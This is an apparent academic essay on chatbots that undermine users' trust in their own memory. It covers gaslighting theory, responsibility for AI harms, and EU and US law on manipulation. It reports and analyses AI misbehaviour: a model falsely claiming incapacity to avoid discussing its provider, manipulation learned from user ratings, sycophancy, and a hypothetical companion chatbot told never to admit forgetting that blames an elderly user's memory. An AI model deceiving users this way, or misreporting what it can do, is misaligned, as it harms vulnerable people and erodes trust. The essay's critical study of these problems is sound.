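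Structures do need people to carry them out, but the objection's conclusion about explanation doesn't follow from that. If every nun had been replaced by another with the same training, Philomena would probably have received much the same treatment. Changing what the convent taught about unmarried mothers would have made more difference to her than changing its staff. In Gregory's case the person mattered more, since a different husband would presumably have left the lamps alone. Whether people or structures explain more seems to vary from case to case.

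The claim that gaslighting requires an aim is harder to answer. The managers who reject the night staff's complaints aren't trying to dominate anyone, so Bagnoli can say that the workers suffer from a bad rule and an unfair stereotype, but not from gaslighting. A defender of Pohlhaus can reply that the workers face the same pressure to doubt themselves whether or not anyone is trying to dominate them.

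### An address that may come from nobody

Unlike a rule about logs, a chatbot can address the employee directly, answer her particular objections and tell her that her behaviour is disappointing. If Bagnoli's objection is that structures can't speak to people, it applies less to a company that uses a chatbot to communicate its rules.

It is a separate question whether anybody is addressing the employee. Bagnoli thinks that blame has proper authority only when it comes from a member of the relevant moral community, which a chatbot probably isn't. But people can submit to an authority that a speaker doesn't have. Philomena defers to the nuns because they represent her community's standards, not because of their personal qualities. The employee might likewise defer to the chatbot as her employer's representative, without believing that it is a person.

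Chatbots therefore fit one view easily and the other only partly. They fit Pohlhaus's definition because it allows a practice or an image to gaslight, and neither is a person. On Bagnoli's account, a chatbot does address its user, but the aim of domination is missing unless someone at the company has that aim and is using the chatbot to pursue it. This suggests that being addressed may be enough to cause the harm Bagnoli describes when no one is behind the address, even if it isn't enough for the wrong.

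Bagnoli's account is also useful because it considers isolation. Paula escapes partly because an elderly neighbour sees her turn back at her own front door, obviously upset, and remarks on it within a policeman's hearing. People usually talk to chatbots alone, so nobody is there to notice. An investigator should ask whether the employee had anyone to show the exchange to.

The way chatbots present information may add to this isolation. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) notes that a search engine returns several documents to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer. It calls it "Epistemia" when plausible wording takes the place of checking, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. This makes people too sure rather than too doubtful, so it isn't gaslighting. But when a user's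 memory conflicts with the chatbot's answer, she doesn't see the other sources that might have supported her.

### When a platform denies what its users noticed

In a 2021 article, the communication scholar Kelley Cotter used the term "black box gaslighting" for a problem she had studied on Instagram. Some influencers believed Instagram was "shadowbanning" them, meaning it showed their posts to fewer people without telling them. The company denied it. Cotter argued that platforms can use their reputation as the only real authorities on their own algorithms to undermine users' confidence in what they know and to make criticism of the algorithms seem less credible.

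Suppose a photographer's posts normally reach 5,000 people, but for a month every post with a certain hashtag reaches about 400. She concludes that the platform is hiding them. The platform announces that shadowbanning doesn't exist, and she can't inspect the algorithm to check. She has to weigh the pattern in her own figures against the word of the only party that could confirm her conclusion.

The denial could be a lie. It could also be true if the platform uses "shadowbanning" only for hiding an entire account and calls what happened to her posts "ranking". That would be a dispute about words in Podosky's sense, although she would probably think the platform was denying what she saw. Or she could be wrong. Perhaps the hashtag went out of fashion, and her followers lost interest.

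The platform knows more than she does, so it is sometimes reasonable for her to defer to it. The pressure becomes unwarranted when the platform asks for trust on a disputed point and prevents anyone from checking. She could gather better evidence by posting similar pictures with and without the hashtag, in random order, for several weeks. If the gap persisted, a general denial would not be a good reason for her to distrust her figures. This example is only partly structural, because somebody wrote the announcement and an investigator can ask what that person knew.

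### A model that won't discuss its maker

With a chatbot, the denial can come from the product itself. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* examines one 86-turn conversation with one model. The model analysed outside companies and even fictional organisations, but when the user asked about its own provider or that provider's policies, it repeatedly gave replies such as "this functionality is not available" or said it would need internal documents.

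If the model could do the same task for other companies without their internal documents, these explanations were false or at least incomplete. The paper calls the pattern "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness, in which people or animals that have had no control over something unpleasant stop trying to escape it even when they can. It sorts the model's replies into normal performance, refusals, and remarks about the model's own role or limits, and finds that such remarks tended to accompany refusals.

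The paper also models the tendency to refuse as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C)))

where A is the pressure on the model to follow policy, C is its competence at the task, and β is how sharply it responds to the difference. When A equals C, the tendency is one half, and it rises as pressure outweighs competence. But the paper infers A and C from the conversation, including the refusals themselves, so the formula describes the pattern without explaining it.

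A single conversation of 86 turns is very little evidence. The model reads its earlier replies, so the turns are far from independent tests, and one conversation can't show whether other users or other models would produce the same result. The paper acknowledges this and makes no claim about how common the pattern is, what causes it or whether anyone intended it. It also allows for innocent causes, such as caution about legal liability.

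A better test would give several models the same request hundreds of times in fresh conversations, changing only the company's name. If a model refused far more often when the request named its own maker, the selectivity would be real. To find out whether the model also tends to gaslight, testers would have to point out the difference to it and see how it responds. If it responds that it can't explain the difference, it doesn't undermine the user's judgment, but if it responds that it treats all companies alike and suggests she has misread its replies, it puts her in the photographer's position.

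### Epistemic injustice in generative AI

Researchers have also applied the idea of epistemic injustice to generative AI without making gaslighting central. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, describe four forms:

1. *Amplified testimonial injustice:* a model repeats and spreads prejudices from its training data that make some people seem less credible.
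2. *Manipulative testimonial injustice:* people use a model to fabricate material that discredits others.
3. *Hermeneutical ignorance:* a model lacks the concepts to make sense of some people's experiences ("hermeneutical" means "relating to interpretation").
4. *Hermeneutical access injustice:* a model gives some people worse access to knowledge than others, for example because of the language they speak.

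This harm comes mostly from other people discounting what someone says, and only sometimes from her doubting herself. If a model's summary of a complaint makes a manager less likely to believe a worker, the model has contributed to an injustice even if the worker never doubts herself. It could also contribute to gaslighting if she reads the summary and trusts it over her own experience. Kay and colleagues think people may do this because AI-generated text seems objective.

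Their survey of earlier work covers software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. According to the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi, such software can establish what "addiction" means in a patient's diagnosis without anyone deciding it. A patient who disagrees with her score may therefore have to contest that meaning as well as the score itself. This resembles second-order gaslighting, except that no person is arguing with her.

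Kay and colleagues open with a case of what they call "environmental gaslighting" that involves no AI. After Flint, Michigan, decided in 2013 to change its water supply, residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them. Academic researchers later found alarming levels of lead. Individuals were partly to blame, since officials also concealed an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease to protect reputations. The residents continued to trust what they saw and smelled. Real institutional cases are likely to be mixed like this, with some people hiding things, others following procedure, and victims trusting their own perceptions to varying degrees.

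### Telling structural gaslighting from error at scale

Making many mistakes isn't by itself structural gaslighting. If a bug deletes one approval in a hundred at random, a company that handles 10,000 approvals will wrongly deny about 100 of them. The problem ends once somebody reports the bug and an engineer fixes it.

An auditor could begin by checking whose complaints are wrongly rejected. Rejection rates alone aren't enough, because one group may make more mistaken claims than another. Suppose the auditor checks 50 rejected complaints from day staff and 50 from night staff against screenshots. If 5 of the day staff and 30 of the night staff were right, this shows only that the errors fall mainly on night staff.

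The company's handling of complaints is more revealing. If managers consider night staff unreliable because most of their past complaints were rejected, the managers are treating their own decisions as evidence, and each wrongful rejection makes the next one easier. Berenstain describes structural gaslighting as this sort of loop, which draws on existing disadvantage and adds to it. An ordinary error usually creates no such loop, because complaints about it tend to help people find the fault.

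The company could also change the people or the chatbot. If the same false denials continue with new managers and a different model, the log and the rule are the cause. If the denials stop when one manager leaves, the auditor should look more closely at that manager.

To measure the effect on the workers, researchers could compare each group's confidence in its memory with its accuracy. If night staff are as accurate as day staff but much less confident, and their confidence falls the longer they work under the rule, the arrangement is probably damaging their self-trust. If their confidence is intact, the company has disbelieved them unfairly but hasn't made them doubt themselves, although its rule might still tend to do so.

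If the company learns about the missing approvals but keeps the rule because rejected holidays save money, somebody has chosen to let the harm continue. The harm still reaches workers through a structure, but it is no longer accidental, which matters when deciding who should answer for it.

### What the wider word costs

By Berenstain's definition, a philosophy book can be structural gaslighting. *White Feminist Gaslighting* makes this charge against Fricker's book on epistemic injustice, partly because Fricker blames bad luck for some people's difficulty in making sense of their experiences when, according to Berenstain, the cause is oppression. The criticism may well be right, but if every explanation that wrongly leaves out oppression is gaslighting, calling something gaslighting no longer implies that anyone's self-trust is at risk.

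Disagreeing in good faith also becomes harder. Two researchers may honestly differ about how much of a health gap is due to housing, and at least one of them must be wrong. If being wrong in a certain direction makes a researcher a gaslighter, a chatbot that summarised her research would be one too. The accusation adds nothing to the evidence and may discourage her from discussing it.

Pohlhaus's definition avoids most of these problems because it requires unwarranted pressure on someone to doubt their own perception. It covers the night staff and, if the platform is hiding her posts, the photographer. It excludes the BiDil approval, which could be described more plainly, for example as "a misleading explanation that hid the effects of racism". But the word "gaslighting" still implies that someone schemed, and a manager who knows nobody did may stop listening.

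The night staff could complain without using the word "gaslighting". They could say, "The log loses our approvals, and you treat us as unreliable when we say so." The company can check both claims, and fixing the log would address only the first.

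## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer, system and user

When an HR chatbot wrongly denies having approved an employee's holiday, everyone involved can blame someone else. Her employer didn't write the reply, the developer has never heard of her, and blaming the chatbot achieves little. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is morally responsible in such cases, while others think several people are.

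### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004, that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they have enough control over, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
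3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, and it can't learn without making mistakes.
4. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can therefore predict or control everything it does, and often nobody can supervise it.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

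Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As Königs (2022) explains in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin".

Chatbots don't fit the argument perfectly, because most stop training before release, while the lift keeps learning after the sale. A chatbot's developer can therefore test the same model that users will get, but still can't predict every reply. Matthias argues that statistics don't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing how well 97 per cent of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors.

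That seems wrong. Suppose tests show that the HR chatbot falsely denies 2 in 100 real approvals when employees ask about them, and employees ask 5,000 such questions a year. The employer can expect about 100 false denials a year. It can't predict who will receive them, but it knows enough to decide whether to give the chatbot access to the log.

### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

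In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarizes his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible. If we can't, and the machine can't properly be blamed either, then it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame. When a storm blows a healthy tree onto a parked car, the car's owner may want someone to blame, but nobody is responsible.

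Unlike a storm, a company chooses how it operates. An employer that replaces its HR staff with a chatbot and leaves employees nobody else to ask has helped create the lack of human involvement that it would then use as an excuse.

Königs allows that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they should worry us. Suppose an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, and she makes no effort to reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is negligent, because she failed to take reasonable care. If she also knew that the risk was high when she sent the vehicle out, she was reckless. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone took care and nobody meant any harm. Careless people remain responsible, which counts against critics' fear that gaps will encourage carelessness.

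The same reasoning applies to gaslighting. An employer is negligent if it never checks whether its chatbot can read its own approvals, and reckless if it knows the chatbot blames employees' memories and keeps using it. The employer can be either without wanting anyone to doubt themselves. The dispute over whether gaslighting requires an aim affects what we should call the harm, but not whether the employer deserves blame for it.

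Königs may be too optimistic about incentives, though. Blame discourages carelessness only if other people can discover the carelessness, and the company usually holds the records of what it tested and knew. Somebody is still to blame, so this isn't a responsibility gap, but it may affect the company's behaviour in much the same way as one.

Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, question whether we can judge negligence at all. Developers start a neural network from random numbers and train it on random batches of data, so the network they get is one of an enormous number they could have got. Søgaard and Stamatiou infer that nobody can separate its foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so developers are responsible either for everything it does or for nothing. They add that human behaviour is just as opaque, so machines don't create a new responsibility gap.

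But they call an event foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability, which is too strict. A drunk driver will probably get home without hitting anyone, yet the risk of a crash is the reason he shouldn't drive. Likewise, a developer doesn't have to predict a particular reply. The harm is foreseeable if the developer could have found out that its model sometimes tells people they are confused when they are right.

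Some harm will occur even when everyone is careful. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener adapts Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to tell the parents that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, people who cause or help cause a harm they had a duty to guard against owe the victim an explanation, even if the explanation shows that they don't deserve blame.

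Kiener thinks the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, because so many people help build and run an AI system. It is impractical to hold all of them responsible and arbitrary to pick a few. One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Before anything goes wrong, an employer could name a manager to answer for the chatbot's decisions. This would help the employee even if nobody was at fault, because she first needs someone with access to the records to tell her that she remembered correctly.

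### Who stands behind a chatbot's words

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr describes a responsibility gap that can arise without physical harm. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend in particular a true statement and a good reason for making it. A promise creates a similar duty to the person who receives it. When a chatbot states or promises something, it is unclear who has these duties.

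Many philosophers consider the chatbot a proxy through which the people or company behind it speak. Löhr accepts this for purchases. Someone who orders chocolate from Amazon through its voice assistant, Alexa, and receives socks has a complaint against Amazon. But Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, whose manual warns that it needs about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. The device isn't defective, because it is supposed to learn from its mistakes. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't accountable for this failure, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of being accountable either.

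Löhr thinks this leaves two options. We can broaden our idea of responsibility to include such chatbots, or we can say that they never really assert or promise anything, in which case we have no words for what they do. Löhr prefers the first.

The HR chatbot is more like the chocolate order. Granting holidays is the employer's business, and it put the chatbot in charge of that, so it owes the employee her holiday and a true account of what the chatbot told her. The oven example also seems to rely on a confusion between deserving blame and owing a correction. A newspaper owes its readers a correction when a freelance writer makes an honest mistake, even if the editors did nothing wrong and had printed a warning that the paper's writers are still learning.

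Löhr's gap is more convincing when a chatbot says something personal. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user that it will be there when her test results arrive, and the next day denies having said so. The company never promised her this and could hardly do it itself. Perhaps nobody made her a promise, but the company can still be held responsible for letting her believe that somebody had.

### What a chatbot can't do after a wrong

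Chatbots apologise readily. In an example from *Chatbot apologies*, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was. It asked what the question had been about and said it wanted to help make things right.

The paper compares such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the most significant human apologies, which typically have twelve features. These include accepting blame for something one is actually responsible for, feeling sorrow or guilt, and promising not to do it again.

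A chatbot can't take responsibility for a wrong if it isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible, or regret the wrong if there is no feeling behind its words. Repair is harder for the many chatbots that keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it. Even if a chatbot does better next time, the improvement needn't come from a decision expressed in its apology.

Chatbots also tend to apologise when a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. This is a particular problem for someone who doubts her memory. If the HR chatbot apologises after the employee objects, she can't tell whether it has found a record of her approval or is only responding to her annoyance.

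*Chatbot apologies* suggests that better systems might apologise only when they have made a mistake, and might give users a credible sign that they won't repeat it. In a dispute over an approval, a chatbot would help even more by saying that it can't see the record and so can't tell who is right. The employer can then confirm what happened, restore the holiday and repair the log.

### The case for holding the system responsible

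We already hold some nonhuman entities responsible, such as companies. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines could be responsible in the same way. Responsibility requires an aim, control over an action, and knowledge of the harm that will follow. A company can meet these conditions through its votes, policies and plans. An intelligent machine also pursues a goal and works out how to reach it, so it might seem to meet them too. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports that Christian List has defended a form of responsibility for some AI systems by comparing them to groups.

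Courtenage excuses machines from blame because their designers determine the beliefs and desires they act on. This makes a machine like a person whom someone has secretly manipulated. A company is different because people who can choose freely make its decisions. Oddly, on this view, a chatbot that manipulates its users would escape blame because its makers had, in effect, manipulated it.

This argument may not permanently exclude language models from being responsible. Developers don't choose a model's beliefs one by one, and Courtenage accepts that a machine with a loose enough design might have the freedom that responsibility requires.

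Löhr quotes more direct objections. Philip Nickel finds it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise, and Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility can't be bad for a system with no interests of its own. Tigard is open to attributing some kinds of responsibility to machines, but *Find the Gap* notes that even Tigard accepts that they can't answer for themselves as moral agents. Correcting a machine can make it behave better in future, but somebody has to make the correction.

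Finding an intention in the chatbot wouldn't settle whether it is responsible. A small child can do something on purpose without understanding the harm, and we don't hold the child responsible. If tests showed that the HR chatbot was trying to make the employee doubt herself, it might meet Abramson's definition of gaslighting and still not be blameworthy. Blaming the chatbot also wouldn't help the employee, since it can't compensate her, and would give both companies an excuse.

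### Four questions for each party

To decide how far a party is responsible, we can ask:

1. *What could it foresee?* It need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact reply.
2. *What could it change?* This includes deciding not to release the product.
3. *What did it gain?*
4. *What did it do after warnings?*

Foresight and control are Matthias's conditions for responsibility. The question about gain comes from Søgaard and Stamatiou's Flipside Argument, that developers who profit from a network's successes should also answer for its failures. Taken alone, this would make even a careful developer blameworthy for every failure. It is more reasonable to let gain affect how much care we expect and who should pay to put things right. As Königs points out, it may be fair to ask someone to pay for harm they aren't to blame for. Warnings matter because someone who has been warned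 can't use ignorance as an excuse.

Responsibility for manipulation by an AI system won't divide into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Kiener borrows Michael Zimmerman's distinction between being fully responsible and being solely responsible. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. Similarly, a developer can't reduce its own blame by showing that the deployer was careless too.

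The developer controls the training data, the rewards and the tests before release. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to manipulate only the users who are vulnerable to it. A developer that trains on such feedback today can't reasonably claim that this result was unforeseeable. Developers can't anticipate everything deployers will do, but they can test the model with the sorts of instructions deployers are likely to write.

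The deployer controls the chatbot's persona, its memory and the targets set for its use. Telling a chatbot to sound certain makes its mistakes more convincing. Deleting old notes may cause the chatbot to deny conversations that took place, though keeping them may help it identify people who are easy to influence. A target for minutes of use gives staff a reason to keep anything that makes the chatbot hard to stop using. The deployer often hears complaints first, so it may become unable to claim ignorance before the developer does.

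Users know, or could easily learn, that chatbots make mistakes, but they can't always check for them. Gurko could look up the mayor's name, while the HR employee couldn't see the log. A user who could have checked and didn't has usually wronged nobody, and a company that encouraged her to trust its product is in a poor position to criticise her for trusting it. Users are more clearly responsible when they put others at risk. A manager who disciplines an employee because of a chatbot's output, without opening the log, is to blame for that. A man who instructs a chatbot to convince his partner that she is losing her memory is gaslighting her himself.

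### What developers know and undertake

Developers' documents show that they expect models to be capable of manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro included a test of this ability. But the framework covers severe, large-scale harm, so a model could pass while making a few hundred employees doubt themselves without good reason. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion through other rules. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports tests for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions, which are closer to the everyday problem.

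Some developers have also published rules for their models' behaviour. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It should also not manipulate users against their interests, even if a deployer wants it to. Publishing these rules doesn't prove that Claude follows them, but it shows that Anthropic has foreseen the harm and accepted some duty to prevent it, so users can hold the company to its own standard.

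How a company responds to a warning is often more telling. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release. The company went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. It later said it thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. OpenAI had a warning and could have waited, so the release looks careless, although the quick withdrawal counts in its favour.

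### One product and two companies

Suppose a developer called Castell trains a language model, and a company called Pippin uses it in Robin, a companion chatbot for people who live alone. In early March, Irene, who is 76, tells Robin that her daughter will visit on 2 May. When Irene mentions the visit in late April, Robin replies that she never told it about it before and that she may be getting muddled. Irene begins ringing her daughter several times a day to check things she used to remember.

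Investigators find Irene's original message in a backup. They learn that Pippin deletes Robin's notes after 30 days to save money. Pippin also instructs Robin never to admit forgetting anything, because people spend more time with a friend who seems to remember everything. The investigators rerun the conversation 100 times under each of three conditions.

| Robin's notes | Instruction never to admit forgetting | Replies that blame Irene's memory |
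|---|---|---|
| Deleted | In place | 55 |
| Deleted | Removed | 3 |
| Kept | In place | 0 |

Pippin could have prevented nearly all of these replies by keeping the notes or removing the instruction. It saved money by deleting the notes and gained longer conversations from the instruction. Before Irene's conversation in April, it had received 40 similar complaints and changed nothing. Pippin was reckless, although nobody there wanted Irene to doubt her memory.

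Castell had found before release that its model blamed the user's memory in about 3 of every 100 disputes where the model lacked information. Castell told its customers this and advised them to make their chatbots admit when a record was missing. Whether Castell was negligent depends on how easily it could have reduced that rate, and on whether it knew that Pippin was selling to older people, many of whom already worry about their memory. If it knew, it should probably have asked to see Robin's instructions. If Castell had kept the rate secret, it would clearly be to blame, and Pippin's recklessness would not excuse it.

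Irene did nothing wrong, since she could not have known that the notes were gone. An apology from Robin would be worth very little to her. Somebody from Pippin should tell her that she remembered correctly and contact the 40 people who complained before her. Castell owes her an account of what its tests found. It should also warn its other customers, because any of them could have written the same instruction.

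## Applying laws on manipulation and harm by chatbots

Pippin wronged Irene by selling a companion chatbot that told her she was getting muddled, but it may not have broken any law. A court might accept everything the investigators found and still decide that Irene's loss of confidence isn't a kind of harm the law compensates. The chatbot's lack of intent matters less, because many laws on dangerous products and misleading sales don't require it.

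### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
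4. The result causes significant harm to those people or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies to both "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, so Pippin would be the provider of Robin even though Castell built the underlying model. An employer that uses another company's HR chatbot would be a deployer.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) give examples of subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, a message tailored to a person's weaknesses, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice in a scam. The ban can apply even when people are aware of the influence, as long as they can't control or resist it. It might therefore cover a chatbot that openly made an employee feel guilty,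 which Susser and colleagues' definition would exclude.

Authorities normally judge whether a technique impairs people's decisions by considering an average member of the group it affects. This test could miss a chatbot that manipulates only its most vulnerable users. The European Commission therefore allows authorities to consider particular individuals instead, especially when the manipulation is personalised.

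### "Purposefully" and "effect"

The word "purposefully" seems to require an aim, while "effect" seems to make one unnecessary. We could reconcile them by requiring a purpose for the technique but not for the resulting distortion. For example, an app's maker might deliberately use guilt to keep people talking without wanting anyone to neglect their friends. On this reading, a company would escape the ban if its chatbot had learned to use guilt without anyone choosing the technique.

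The European Commission interprets the ban more broadly. It counts techniques designed to undermine people's free choice, as well as those that "objectively aim" to, and it accepts that the aim may be the system's own. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulation from its training data, and the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this possibility. It might also learn manipulation because it earns better human ratings, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Pepp and colleagues' condition is narrower, because it seems to exclude a chatbot that merely copies guilt trips from human text.

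The guidelines treat deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which "purposefully" doesn't apply. Presenting false information can be enough if it has the effect of deceiving people and undermining their choices.

Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was likely. A chatbot that makes something up may also be exempt, particularly if the provider warned users about its limitations, built in safeguards, and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health and education. ChatGPT's mistake about the mayor of New York would probably be exempt, and it did no serious harm anyway.

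A company can break the ban without intending harm if the harm was foreseeable. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people stay healthy, but the chatbot pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The company doesn't intend this, but it still breaks the ban if it could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and come to serious harm, and it took no suitable precautions. This is close to the ordinary legal idea of negligence.

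A court could disagree with this interpretation. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) points out that the guidelines aren't binding. The guidelines also recommend interpreting the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The drafting history supports the Commission on "effect". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers changed the original proposal so that the ban would also cover unintended distortion. But they also chose the word "purposefully", and a court may be reluctant to read it as meaning almost nothing. A company whose chatbot had learned a harmful technique by itself would probably make that argument.

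### Whether lost self-trust is significant harm

The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The European Commission includes psychological harm, which it says may build up slowly. To judge whether harm is significant, it considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If Irene permanently lost confidence in her memory, the harm would be serious by several of these measures.

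A bigger obstacle is that the ban only covers harm that results from the distorted behaviour. Loss of self-trust usually comes earlier and causes that behaviour. The HR employee, for example, doubts her memory, drops her claim and loses a week off. Her self-doubt might satisfy the third condition, but then only the lost holiday could satisfy the fourth, and that harm is probably too small.

Loss of self-trust alone probably isn't enough under the ban, but Irene has a better case if her self-doubt changes how she lives. She might start asking Robin when to take her tablets, and fall ill when it gets the time wrong. Or she might rely on Robin for everything she used to remember, and lose more confidence. That further loss would follow from her changed behaviour, so it could count as harm under the ban.

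Article 5(1)(b) might suit Irene better. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the person was less able to make an informed decision. The European Commission doesn't count loneliness as one of these vulnerabilities, but Irene's age could qualify. Her lawyers would have to show that Robin exploited her age, perhaps by arguing that a 76-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to believe she is getting muddled.

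Even if Pippin broke either ban, the Act provides for fines on the company, not compensation for Irene. She might seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. But it covers psychological damage only if medically recognised, so Irene would need a diagnosis of a condition such as an anxiety disorder.

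### Enforcement in Europe

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. As of early December 2026, no authority seems to have announced a decision against a chatbot under Article 5(1)(a).

The Commission has been more active under other rules. In August 2026, it gained powers to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks these rules address (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But what Euronews describes as the first test of the rules concerns hacking rather than manipulation: the Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s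 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

ChatGPT also became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of very large digital services, as BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported in August. Stricter rules require these services to assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being. This requirement could eventually be more useful against chatbots that undermine users' trust in themselves, because a regulator doesn't have to show that a particular user made a harmful decision.

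### What people have sued over in the United States

The closest American equivalent of the EU's ban is probably a Texas law that took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that *intentionally* aims to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. Pippin would not have broken it, since nobody there wanted to hurt Irene. Most American plaintiffs rely on older laws that don't require such an aim.

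In his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin alleges that he developed a delusional disorder involving a theory of faster-than-light travel through using ChatGPT, and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. He accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing that some users would suffer psychosis. Allan Brooks, another user who says ChatGPT fed his delusions, has also sued.

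Others are suing over violence against third parties. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his paranoia before he killed his mother and himself. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a more recent suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. No jury has tested any of these allegations.

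Most of these people say that ChatGPT agreed with them too much, which is the opposite of what Robin did to Irene. But the same legal theories could apply to a chatbot that wrongly contradicts its users. There are four main ones:

1. *Defective design:* the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous, however careful the company was. In California, a plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.
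2. *Failure to warn:* the company didn't warn users about a risk that it knew about or that experts could have known about.
3. *Negligence:* the company didn't take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm.
4. *Unfair or deceptive practices:* the company misled its customers or treated them unfairly.

These generally don't require proof that the company meant to hurt or mislead anyone. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses all four and adds "negligent undertaking", which means taking on the job of protecting someone and doing it carelessly.

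Irwin's accusations about what OpenAI knew could still help his case, because a company that knew about a risk would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. In California, a plaintiff must also prove malice, oppression or fraud to win punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

A few claims do depend on intent. Four of the California cases rely partly on a crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The families would presumably have to show that OpenAI or someone who worked there acted deliberately. Proving that ChatGPT had an aim wouldn't be enough, because it isn't a legal person and can't commit a crime.

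Design claims raise a different problem. Traditional tests focus on what was wrong with a product's design, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that these tests fit language models badly when nobody can trace a reply to specific programming. The investigators have already traced Robin's replies to Pippin's instruction never to admit forgetting, so Irene's lawyers could avoid this problem by calling that instruction the defect. In other cases, plaintiffs might blame a decision to train on users' ratings, but they would need the developer's records to show that the decision caused the harm.

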